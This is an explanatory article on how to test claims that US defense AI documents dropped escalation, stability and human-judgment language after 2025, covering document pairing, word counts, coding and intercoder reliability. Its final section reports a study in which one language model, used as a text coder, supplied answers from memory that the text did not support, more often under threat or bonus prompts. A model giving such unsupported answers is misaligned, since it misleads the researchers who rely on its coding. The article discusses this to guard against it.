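# Escalation and Stability Language in US Defense AI Documents, 2022 to 2026: What Changed and What It Shows

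## The claim and the documents behind it

The United States Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and a set of ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2020. From 2022 onward, two administrations added strategies for adopting AI, presidential memoranda to the national security agencies, a reissued weapons directive, and a declaration that other governments could join. President Joe Biden's officials wrote most of these documents. President Donald Trump took office in January 2025, and his officials have since issued their own, with a heavy emphasis on getting AI into service faster. In September 2025, Trump also gave the department a second name, the Department of War.

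Some readers claim that since 2025 US defense AI documents have dropped the language of escalation, stability and human judgment in favor of speed and adoption. Because this claim is about wording, anyone with the documents can check it term by term, and it may hold for some terms but not others. People usually offer it as evidence that the Pentagon has loosened its rules or changed how it fights, but wording alone would not establish either.

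### Who makes the claim

Versions of the claim appeared within days of each new text. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI strategy for the department, and Defense One reported in *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) that it "omits any mention of ethical use of AI". In June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25, Biden's October 2024 memorandum on the same subject. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), published by the military affairs site Small Wars Journal, described a shift "from cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected mainly to the loss of NSM-25's companion framework, which had prohibited some uses of AI and set minimum risk practices for others. NSPM-11 "provides no such framework",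 EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

These complaints are narrower than the full claim. Defense One writes about ethics, EPIC about rights, and Small Wars Journal about the order of priorities, though Small Wars Journal also notes that Trump kept language on human accountability and civil liberties. None of the three says that the words "escalation" or "stability" have disappeared. Other critics do worry about stability, but they are predicting events rather than describing the documents' wording. The Nation (2026) expects "an accelerated AI arms race", and Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, expects accidents and miscalculations to feed an "escalatory spiral". The part of the claim about those two words therefore goes beyond what these critics have shown and needs its own evidence.

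The most interesting dissent comes from Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden who worked on the current weapons directive. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of short essays by him and Vinh Nguyen, he finds "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11 once the rhetoric is set aside. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, partly agrees. He calls the memorandum "neither deregulation nor acceleration" and thinks it requires speed and safeguards together. Horowitz has no obvious motive to flatter a text that replaced his own administration's, though he helped build the older policy and may be quick to recognize it in the new one. Separately, he doubts whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out what it has written.

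### The terms in dispute

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, two navies that exchange fire over a disputed reef might be bombing each other's ports a week later. Defense memos also use "escalate" in the unrelated office sense of passing a problem to a superior.

Strategic stability means that rivals have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms for fear of a first strike. It depends on each side's confidence that enough of its forces would survive an attack to hit back. The Arms Control Association explains in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* how AI could weaken that confidence. If rivals could find and continuously track a country's submarines, missile launchers and bombers, that country might doubt that its nuclear forces would survive. It would then have reason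 to use them early in a crisis or to build many more.

The worry about unintended escalation is that an automated weapon may attack something its operators never meant to attack, and that the fighting may then grow faster than people can stop it. The Pentagon calls such an attack an unintended engagement, and its 2012 weapons policy aimed to make these failures rarer and less harmful. The Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time that the causes the policy's drafters had in mind included human error, coding mistakes, degraded communications and enemy cyberattacks. The side under fire cannot easily tell whether an attack was ordered or was a malfunction. If it also relies on automated systems, it may fire back before people in either capital have worked out what happened, and that reply can trigger more fire from the other side's systems. In slower crises, leaders have used the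 time between attack and reply to hold fire, ask questions and telephone the adversary. Software that only advises can also cause trouble. The Arms Control Association quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warning that a picture of the battlefield assembled by AI "may create false confidence" in the information behind nuclear decisions. No publicly known war has started in this way, so the argument rests on reasoning about how such systems and their owners would interact.

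Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A person does not have to approve every shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human involvement, and the Pentagon permits such weapons subject to review. The standard also differs from "meaningful human control", a phrase from the international debate that Defense One treats as American policy. What level is appropriate remains open, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the directive's phrase "has lacked a clear definition". The standard is easy to apply when software gathers data and makes recommendations while people decide, but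 harder to apply as the machine takes on more of the decision. In the easy case, Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, describe human judgment as "active, visible, and attributable".

Since 2020, the Pentagon has used the term "Responsible AI" for its ethical principles for AI and the processes meant to apply them. The principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In January 2026, Hegseth kept the term but redefined it to concern ideological bias in models and the limits vendors place on military use.

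All four terms are risk vocabulary, meaning the words and phrases in a document that name dangers of military AI or limits on it.

### Who writes what, and whom it binds

Omitting a word from a law has very different significance from omitting it from a press release, but commentary on defense AI often treats the two kinds of text alike.

Congress passes statutes, normally with the president's signature. A statute binds the executive branch, including the president, until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. In Hegseth's strategy, the Department of War (2026) set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The board can waive the Pentagon's own rules but not statutes, which is one reason some senators want the human judgment standard in law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense bill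 that includes the standard, according to Liang, while the House committee's sparer version left more to the Pentagon. A committee's draft has no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law.

A presidential memorandum is an order from the president to the officials who run the executive branch. NSPM-11 has fifteen addressees, including the secretaries of state, war and energy and the directors of the CIA and the FBI. They must carry it out within the law and the money available. Outsiders cannot sue if the officials fail to do so, because the memorandum ends with the usual clause that it creates no enforceable right. The next president can undo such an order in one sentence, as Trump did when he rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

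A Pentagon directive is standing policy that stays in force until the department cancels or replaces it, whatever a secretary says in a speech. The Office of the Under Secretary for Policy drew up the current Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved it. It applies to the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace) and every other part of the Department of Defense, but not to the CIA. The department reissued the directive when it did more because of a ten-year deadline than because of alarm about AI. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that the changes to this one were "relatively minor clarifications and refinements",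 according to Breaking Defense.

A strategy sets out leaders' goals and priorities, and its duties are usually looser. The National Defense Strategy covers the whole department, and the 2022 edition was released with a Nuclear Posture Review, which sets nuclear policy. Other strategies focus on AI, such as the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* of 2022 and the *Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy* of 2023. The White House also issues strategies, such as *America's AI Action Plan* in 2025. A secretary's memo is an order to subordinates, often with deadlines.

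Hegseth's January 2026 document is both a strategy and a memorandum. It is titled as a strategy, but he addressed it to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and agency directors, and it gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) that it was one of three memoranda he issued on January 9. Hegseth's document has a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for NSPM-11, so the public text of each is incomplete.

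Diplomatic declarations bind governments politically but seldom legally. The State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 and invited other states to endorse it. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* records that in 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A government can withdraw its support for such texts by not signing the next one. The United States joined more than 60 countries in endorsing a blueprint at the 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul, then declined to sign the declaration at the following summit in Spain, according to Hiebert; China signed neither.

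Press releases come from public affairs staff and are not binding. The Pentagon issued one for the weapons directive in 2023, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, and another for Hegseth's strategy, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. The second quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era". That line is not in the strategy, though Hegseth wrote there that "speed wins". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) served the same purpose for NSPM-11.

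It is easy to confuse these layers. The Nation reports that Hegseth issued a memorandum on January 9 and launched an "AI Acceleration Strategy" three days later, as though these were two texts, but the department was announcing the memorandum he had already signed. Horowitz quotes NSPM-11 as saying that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption". Those words do not appear in the memorandum, where Trump complains of "undue bureaucracy", and may come from the publicity around it. Such errors matter when comparing wording because a phrase that appeared only in an announcement can be attributed to the order itself.

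### The main texts, 2022 to 2026

The table leaves out press releases and speeches. The two rows in italics mark events that fall between the texts.

| Date | Text | Issuer | Kind | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* | Pentagon | Strategy | Turn the 2020 ethical principles into working procedures |
| October 2022 | National Defense Strategy, with the Nuclear Posture Review | Pentagon | Strategy | Set defense priorities and nuclear policy |
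| January 2023 | Directive 3000.09, reissued | Pentagon | Directive | Govern autonomy in weapon systems |
| February 2023 | *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* | State Department | Diplomatic declaration | Build shared norms among governments |
| November 2023 | *Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy* | Pentagon | Strategy | Spread data and AI tools across the department |
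| October 2024 | NSM-25 | President Biden | Presidential memorandum | Direct the use and safeguarding of AI in national security |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | Presidents of the US and China | Diplomatic declaration | Affirm human control over nuclear use |
| *January 2025* | *Trump succeeds Biden* | | | |
| July 2025 | *America's AI Action Plan* | White House | Strategy | Set AI policy across the government, defense included |
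| *September 2025* | *Pentagon also becomes the "Department of War"* | | | |
| January 2026 | *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* | Secretary Hegseth | Strategy and secretary's memo | Make the military an "AI-first" force |
| January 2026 | National Defense Strategy | Pentagon | Strategy | Set defense priorities |
| June 2026 | NSPM-11 | President Trump | Presidential memorandum | Speed up AI adoption in national security; replace NSM-25 |

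An updated Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, was also due in early September 2026. Trump set that deadline in NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The order worried some in Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what was going into the revision and had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version, written under Biden, is still the latest public text.

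## Choosing documents that can fairly be compared

The choice of documents can make a word seem to disappear when policy has not changed. The Pentagon's 2022 *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* is meant to turn ethical principles into working procedures, so it would be expected to discuss ethics and oversight throughout. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo is six pages of orders about projects, data, hiring and contracts. Cautious language is far rarer in the memo, but that would be true even if no rule had changed in between.

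The choice of documents can also hide the disappearance of a phrase. An analyst who files the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 under "current documents" can report that the phrase "human judgment" still appears. That fairly describes the current rules, but it doesn't show what Trump's officials choose to write, because Biden's officials wrote the directive. Statisticians call this kind of distortion selection bias, which means that the way someone picks the cases skews the result.

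### The matching rule

A fair comparison pairs each text with its nearest equivalent from the other period. The two should be the same kind of document, come from officials of similar authority, address a similar audience and serve a similar purpose. Purpose is the easiest of these to overlook. The Pentagon may issue two strategies, but one written to explain the department to the public will discuss values more than one written to tell program managers what to deliver by March.

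The best evidence that two documents can fairly be compared is a statement by the issuer that one replaces the other. In the text of NSPM-11 published by the White House, Trump wrote that it "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25. The header of the current weapons directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), has the line "Reissues and Cancels" before the name of the 2012 edition. Where no such statement exists, the analyst has to judge which documents to pair, and should do so before searching for any term, because knowing which documents lack the word "escalation" would bias the choice.

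### A precedent from climate policy

The fullest worked example of this approach concerns US federal websites. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a watchdog group, began monitoring them around the start of Trump's first term. Its analysts' weekly checks found striking edits but gave little idea of how common they were. Nost, Gehrke and colleagues (2021) therefore compared thousands of pages at once in *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020*.

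The team started from EDGI's list of 40,378 web addresses. Experts and members of the public had suggested some of these, and software had found the rest by following links. The team kept the pages that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public store of old web pages, had saved in both the first half of 2016 and the first half of 2020, and screened out news pages and very long addresses. That left 9,144 pages, and the team extracted both versions of 8,813 of them. A program then counted 13 terms in each version. Comparing each page with its own earlier version prevents a difference in subject between two pages from being mistaken for a change over time.

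The team chose early 2016 because some officials started to soften their language as soon as Trump won that November. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, renamed its Climate Ready Water Utilities program "Creating Resilient Water Utilities". A later starting point would have missed such edits. NSM-25 doesn't have this problem because Biden signed it on October 24, 2024, shortly before Trump won the presidency again. The team also left out menus and footers, which repeat the same words across many pages.

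Much of the estimated 38% fall in the use of "climate change" came from the removal of whole pages, including the EPA's climate change directory, which the agency took down in April 2017. The study counted a removed page as having lost all its mentions, so the 38% is a good measure of what visitors could still read, but not of how officials reworded the pages they kept.

Nost and colleagues also looked for signs that "resilience" had replaced "climate change." Of 186 pages that used both terms in 2016, 21.5% used "climate change" less and "resilience" more by 2020. They did not treat this as proof that one term had directly replaced the other. Another 89 pages used both terms less, in many cases because the EPA had removed the page.

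Some of the counts are misleading on their own. "Hydraulic fracturing" appeared less often on the sites of Cabinet-level agencies largely because the EPA had shortened the titles of some links, for instance from "Hydraulic Fracturing Study Fact Sheets" to "Fact Sheets". "Climate change" appeared more often on the Federal Register's site, where the government publishes proposed rules, because officials who wanted to repeal climate rules had to refer to their original wording.

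The sample has clear limits, most of which the team acknowledged. It covers only pages that EDGI thought important and the Internet Archive happened to save, so it doesn't represent the whole federal web. It also omits pages created after 2016, so it undercounts "energy independence", which was common on those pages. The team chose the 13 terms that had changed most often in EDGI's earlier reports, which made the study more likely to find large changes. The study also doesn't establish why the words changed. In a 2018 survey that the team cites, 31% of respondents at the EPA said they avoided working on climate change or using the term, so nervous staff may have made some edits without orders from above. EDGI openly criticized the administration, but anyone can check its counts against the archived pages.

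Defense documents are harder to pair than web pages. A web page keeps its address when it is updated, but someone has to decide which new strategy succeeds which old one. There are also only a handful of pairs, so one bad match can change the average a lot, and each pair needs to be checked individually.

### Four defense pairs

The word counts below for NSPM-11 and Hegseth's memo are hand counts. The other three are estimates from the length of the text.

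| Earlier text | Words | Later text | Words | Quality of match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 (2024) | about 10,500 | NSPM-11 (2026) | about 2,700 | Good, but the earlier text is much broader |
| *Data, Analytics, and AI Adoption Strategy* (2023) | about 7,800 | January 2026 strategy memo | about 2,260 | Fair |
| National Defense Strategy (2022) | no count | National Defense Strategy (2026) | no count | Good in kind, weak as a test of AI language |
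| Directive 3000.09 (2012) | no count | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | about 5,600 | Very close, but both predate 2025 |

NSM-25 and NSPM-11 are the same kind of document and carry the same authority, but NSM-25 is much longer. A term that appeared once every 3,000 words would appear three or four times in NSM-25 and about once in NSPM-11, so its absence from NSPM-11 would be weak evidence of a change in language.

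Scope is a bigger problem. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) is addressed to 26 officials, including the heads of the National Science Foundation and the foreign aid agency. It contains orders on visas for skilled workers, screening of synthetic DNA and safety tests of commercial AI models, as well as a section on international governance. NSPM-11 has 15 addressees and focuses much more on the military and the intelligence agencies. The fairest comparison is between NSPM-11 and section 4 of NSM-25, which covers the government's own use of AI for national security, with results for the full texts reported separately.

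EPIC is right that NSPM-11 has nothing like NSM-25's companion framework, which lists prohibited uses. That framework should be compared with the separate policy on governing AI in national security systems that Trump ordered, due within 90 days. His order leaves the policy's content mostly open, calling for "implementation and reporting requirements" but not requiring a list of prohibited uses.

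Hegseth's memo is a better match for the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) than for the ethics pathway, because both are meant to get AI into use across the department. The 2023 strategy also favors speed. Its subtitle is "Accelerating Decision Advantage", and one of its goals is to "remove policy barriers". The two still differ in form. The strategy is a public booklet, introduced by Deputy Secretary Hicks, that also covers data management and ends with an appendix on data quality. The memo is an order with deadlines from Hegseth, who outranks a deputy secretary. The strategy also refers readers to the ethics pathway for more on Responsible AI, so it did not need to cover that subject in full.

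It is also unclear whether Hegseth's memo replaced Hicks's 2023 strategy. The 2023 strategy expressly superseded the department's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy. Hegseth's memo does not say that it supersedes the 2023 strategy, though it orders the department's AI office to bring all existing guidance into line with his directives. In April 2026 the Department of the Air Force (2026) still listed both the memo and the 2023 strategy among the guidance behind its own AI strategy. A term missing from the memo may therefore still be current guidance if it appears in the 2023 strategy and does not conflict with Hegseth's orders.

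The National Defense Strategies are well matched in kind and authority, since Congress requires the defense secretary to publish one. Page counts are a poor guide to their length, though. East Carolina University's library catalogs the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) at 25 pages, while SOF News' *2026 National Defense Strategy*, a post on a military news site, gives 34. Page counts for NSM-25 also differ. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes it as "nearly 40 pages" long, but in the official compilation the definitions near the end start on page 20. A full comparison of the strategies still needs word counts from the official files.

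Subject and tone weaken this pair as a comparison. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* goes through the document topic by topic, from homeland defense to the budget, and has no heading for AI. It finds that the 2026 text often sounds like a political rally, with 47 references to the president. It also notes that the strategy never mentions the all-volunteer force, which every earlier edition discussed. That omission alone doesn't show that the draft has returned. The 2018 strategy, from Trump's first term, would be a useful third text because it could help separate Trump's influence from a longer trend.

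The 2012 and 2023 editions of Directive 3000.09 are the most closely matched pair, with the same number, title and purpose, and they govern the same kind of weapon. They cannot test a claim about 2025, because the Obama administration issued the first and the Biden administration the second. They can serve as a baseline for how much a directive's wording changes in an update that officials describe as minor. Some of the new vocabulary comes from the 2023 edition's requirement that weapons with AI comply with the ethical principles of 2020 and the pathway of 2022, neither of which existed in 2012. Comparing the 2023 directive with its successor would test the claim, once the successor is public.

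### When no later document exists

The 2022 National Defense Strategy came with a Nuclear Posture Review, and in early 2026 CSIS saw no sign of a successor to that review. Readers would most expect to find "escalation" and "stability" in nuclear policy, so comparing the whole 2022 package with the 2026 strategy alone is likely to show a steep drop in those words. Most of that drop could come from the lack of a nuclear review. A fair comparison leaves the review out of the 2022 count and lists it separately as a text with no 2026 counterpart.

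A zero in a table of word counts should mean that officials wrote the comparable document and left the word out. The entry should be "no counterpart" if they wrote no such document, and "not public" if they wrote one but kept it secret. A missing document can matter more than a missing word, but it raises different questions, such as whether the old text still applies and whether the new one is merely late. Biden's National Defense Strategy, for example, took a year and a half, partly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine forced a rewrite.

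The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* needs two entries. As a diplomatic text, it has no later American counterpart among the main documents. It also belongs in the comparison of NSM-25 with NSPM-11. In NSM-25, Biden named the declaration twice in instructions to the State Department, including an order to advance the measures it contains. NSPM-11 does not mention it. The closest equivalent is an order for a strategy to work with allies against threats from foreign AI and share intelligence findings about them. The diplomatic task has clearly changed, but rescinding NSM-25 only ended an instruction to promote the declaration and did not by itself withdraw American support for it.

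### Secret annexes and service strategies

NSM-25 had a classified annex, partly about countering adversaries' use of AI, and its successor was meant to have one too. The public National Defense Strategy is an unclassified summary of a longer secret text, although CSIS could not tell whether the Trump administration had produced the longer version. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials deleted a sentence about escalation from a public text or moved it to an annex, so any finding applies only to public wording. The finding may still be important, since most foreign governments will know only that wording. Public texts were already getting thinner before 2025. CSIS traces tighter limits on what the Pentagon releases to Jim Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, and says Biden's officials kept them.

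In its 2026 strategy, the Department of the Air Force plans to move its data and AI board "from a posture of risk management to a mandate of aggressive barrier removal". This is strong evidence of the Air Force's intentions that year, but not of the whole Pentagon's. Showing a change in written policy would require comparing the strategy with an earlier one from the Air Force. A corpus that adds documents from individual services for 2026 but not for the Biden years would exaggerate any shift. Oddly, the strategy's cover has both a "not for public release" marking and a clearance for open publication.

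### Finding a reliable copy

A page that has moved is easily mistaken for one that has been suppressed. Brainard's *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024) is still online in an archive of Biden's White House site, under a notice that the material is "frozen in time". The Pentagon has put the Department of Defense's press release *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023) in a "historical collection" and warns that links may not work. Even a real removal may not be suppression. Nost and colleagues recount that in 2017 the National Park Service removed the climate action plans of 92 parks, alarming scientists, and later restored them after making them accessible to disabled readers. It is sensible to check archived copies, record the date of each and wait before calling a removal permanent.

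The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) belongs to the same series of presidential documents as the official text of NSM-25, so an analyst can take both memoranda from one official source.

AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, is more convenient because it offers plain text, summaries and thematic tags. It is useful for finding documents but unreliable for counting words, since by its own account its copies are unofficial and may lack footnotes and tables. Its version of NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), omits the introductory material, including a title and subject line that both contain the words "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness". The tags are also a weak basis for comparison.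 The nine risk factors listed for NSM-25 and the seven for the 2023 directive are categories applied by AGORA's editors, and a second editor had yet to check them.

Word counts taken from official files can be too high or too low. The Department of Defense printed the full title of its 2023 strategy, which includes the word "adoption", on more than twenty pages, and a careless search will count each one as a use of the word. Scanned files can cause undercounts. In one scanned copy of the January 2026 memo from the Department of War, text-recognition software read "security" as "st:curity" in one place and the capital I in "AI" as a lowercase L in several others. One of those is the heading in which Hegseth redefines "Responsible AI", so an exact search of that copy for the phrase finds nothing.

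## Counting words and coding what they mean

The January 2026 strategy memo contains "escalat", the stem of "escalate" and "escalation", twice in about 2,260 words, or 0.9 times per 1,000 words. Both uses are about office procedure, so the rate is a misleading measure of the memo's attention to the danger of a widening conflict. Hegseth wanted an under secretary to "escalate" disputes over data to the deputy secretary, and he gave a board the power to "escalate" bureaucratic obstacles.

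Counting is still worth doing because nobody can judge from memory how often two long documents use a term, but it is only one step. The analyst settles the list of terms, cleans the texts, counts the terms, converts the counts to rates, reads and codes every occurrence, tests whether chance could explain the difference in rates, and publishes the texts and codes.

### Choosing the terms and cleaning the text

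The list has to include every variant that will count as a use. The stem "escalat" also matches "de-escalate", which refers to a remedy rather than a danger, so the analyst must decide in advance how to classify it. Along with "stability", the list needs "instability" and "destabilizing", and probably "stable", although that will also bring in mentions of stable software and funding. "Human judgment" has a second spelling, "judgement", and related phrases such as "human control" and "human in the loop". The list also needs "RAI", which some writers use for "Responsible AI".

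An analyst who writes the list after searching can keep only the terms whose use fell. Drawing the list only from the older documents causes a similar but less obvious problem. Words that stand out in one text tend to be less common in the next, because they stood out partly by chance. Someone who picked the 20 most prominent cautious terms in NSM-25 and searched for them in NSPM-11 would probably find a decline even if the drafters' habits had not changed. A better list draws terms from both periods and includes likely replacements.

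Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, a study of AI models as text coders, fixed ten comparisons for each model and archived a cryptographic hash of the plan to show that it came before the results. The hash is a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. Most people who study these defense documents have already read the headlines about them, so they cannot be entirely blind to the answer, but they can still lock their list of comparisons before running a search.

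The next step is to clean the text. The scanned copy of the Department of War memo has stray spaces and misread letters. The heading "Speed Wins" became "Speed Wi ns", "ATO" (an authorization to operate) became "A TO" in one place, and "DoW" became "Do W". Each space inside a word adds one to the word count. A page break also left the page number 4 between "escalate" and "blockers", so a search for "escalate blockers" finds nothing. The analyst should correct the text against the page images, remove page numbers and repeated titles, and log the changes.

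The analyst also needs a rule for what counts as a word. "AI-enabled" could be one word or two, and either choice works if the analyst applies it to both documents. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) makes this point about comparing text collections in general.

### From a hit to a code

The rate is the number of uses divided by the number of words, times 1,000. It makes short and long texts comparable, but in a short text a single use can change it a lot. A third use of "escalate" in Hegseth's memo would have raised the rate from 0.9 to 1.3. The raw count should always appear next to the rate.

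The next step is to read the hits in a concordance, which lists each use with the words around it. The first "escalate" is in a paragraph on data. Any office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who will "remediate or escalate to the Deputy Secretary". The second is in the paragraph on the Barrier Removal Board, which may "escalate blockers for immediate resolution". Both instructions are meant to speed up adoption. Coded by meaning, the memo uses "escalate" twice to mean referring a problem upward and never to mean a growing conflict.

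Sense is the most important thing to record, but four other fields are useful:

- **Quotation marks.** Writers often use them to keep a word at a distance. Hegseth put them around "equities", Washington jargon for the stakes that different offices have in a decision, and told staff to approach such questions "as if we were at war".
- **Negation.** "Commanders must assess the risk of escalation" and "commanders need not assess the risk of escalation" both score one hit.
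- **Whose conduct.** A warning that China's weapons threaten stability places no limit on American ones.
- **Duty or aspiration.** An order with a deadline is different from a hope, and some uses are neither.

Here is how five passages from the memo might look on a coding sheet. None is negated, so the table leaves that field out.

| Words in the memo | Sense | In quotation marks | Whose conduct | Duty or aspiration |
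|---|---|---|---|---|
| "remediate or escalate to the Deputy Secretary" | Refer to a superior | No | An under secretary | Duty |
| "escalate blockers for immediate resolution" | Refer to a superior | No | The Barrier Removal Board | Neither (a power) |
| "Responsible AI" | Name of a policy | Yes | The Pentagon | Neither (a heading) |
| "be responsible for the co-evolution" | Be in charge of | No | Officials who lead AI integration | Duty |
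| "risks of not moving fast enough" | Danger of delay | No | The Pentagon | Duty, loosely worded |

The last row shows why even an obvious danger word needs to be read in context. "Risk" and "risks" appear three times in the memo. One use is about the danger of being slow, another is about the danger of "imperfect alignment", which Hegseth considers smaller, and the third is in an instruction to approach "risk tradeoffs" with a wartime attitude. A reader who saw only the count would infer caution, but the passages are mostly arguments against caution.

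### Checking that coders agree

A code isn't much use if another careful reader would have chosen a different one. So at least two people should code the same passages independently, using the same written instructions.

Coders might disagree about the phrase "imperfect alignment." In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, but in a bureaucracy it means getting offices to agree with one another. Hegseth uses "aligned" and "aligns" in roughly the second sense elsewhere in the memo. The sentence makes sense under either reading, so one coder's answer does not settle what the phrase means.

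The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed among the coders, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if codes were assigned to passages at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A negative value means the coders disagree more than they would by chance.

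Two people might read 100 passages and each mark five as warning about conflict, with only one passage in common. They disagree on eight passages and agree on 92, so their raw agreement is 92%. The expected disagreement is calculated from all 200 codes pooled together, of which 10 are "yes" and 190 are "no". Two codes drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × 10 × 190 / (200 × 199), or about 0.095. Alpha is then 1 − 0.08 / 0.095, or about 0.16. Raw agreement is much higher because it counts the 91 passages that neither person marked.

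Artstein describes an even more extreme case, in which two people each search about 19,000 words for a feature that occurs about 200 times. If they marked completely different sets of 200, they would still agree on about 98% of the words.

This matters for defense documents because warnings about escalation are likely to be rare in them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same pattern when coders relabeled texts from published studies. In four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, raw agreement was above 85% but alpha was below 0.45. Those coders had no training or practice round, which probably lowered their agreement. With only 100 texts, changing one label can also move alpha a lot. In the example above, alpha would double to about 0.33 if one coder marked one more passage that the other had already marked.

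Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.80 or more as reliable and 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applied those cut-offs to 46 AI models, comparing each with expert human coding. The cut-offs are conventions, and they help little when a memo uses "escalate" only twice. It makes more sense to calculate alpha over the hits from all the documents and to list the passages the coders disagreed on. Even a high alpha does not show that the codes are right, because two coders with the same politics may misread a passage in the same way.

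### Using language models as coders

Large language models can code thousands of passages in the time a person takes to code a few dozen. The main defense texts have few enough search hits that people can read every one, so a model would be more useful for extending the comparison to speeches, budget papers and guidance from the individual services.

The main risk in this kind of work is that a model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the text. Wang and Song tested three commercial models on short invented texts that used the names of 995 well-known people. When a text contradicted what the models had learned about the person, all three followed the text. Problems arose when the text didn't contain the answer. One text said only that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna coded her occupation as entertainment, although the correct code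 was "cannot determine".

When the text gave no occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna filled one in from memory for 17.0% of the famous names and for none of the invented names used as a control. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, never did this for occupation, age or country. Of GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported answers, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so fact-checking would have caught almost none of them. Some ordinary-sounding instructions made the problem worse. Telling the model that experts would check its labels and that inaccurate coders would be removed raised the occupation figure by 8.7 percentage points, and offering a bonus for specific answers raised it by 12.4.

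When the question is about missing words, many passages will not contain the answer. A model trained on the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles might see the phrase "Responsible AI" and record a commitment to reliable and governable systems that the passage does not contain. It might also interpret a sentence more harshly because it contains Hegseth's name. These risks are extrapolated from Wang and Song, who studied facts about people and not the meaning of policies, but the precautions take little effort. The codebook should include "cannot determine", and the analyst can replace names, dates and "Department of War" with neutral labels. In the experiment, masking names reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported answers on occupation, age and country to zero, as did a one-sentence reminder that the person in the text was not the celebrity.

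Masking will work less well on a memo with a style as distinctive as Hegseth's, because a model or a human coder could probably identify the period from the phrase "Warrior Ethos" alone.

Other biases may remain. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested models that label text for a bias toward socially desirable answers, and found that the models' behavior substantially distorted estimates of how common a category was. An analyst could also try different models and instructions until one gives a preferred result, a problem that *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) addresses. Choosing the model and instructions in advance, and checking the results with a second model, would limit this.

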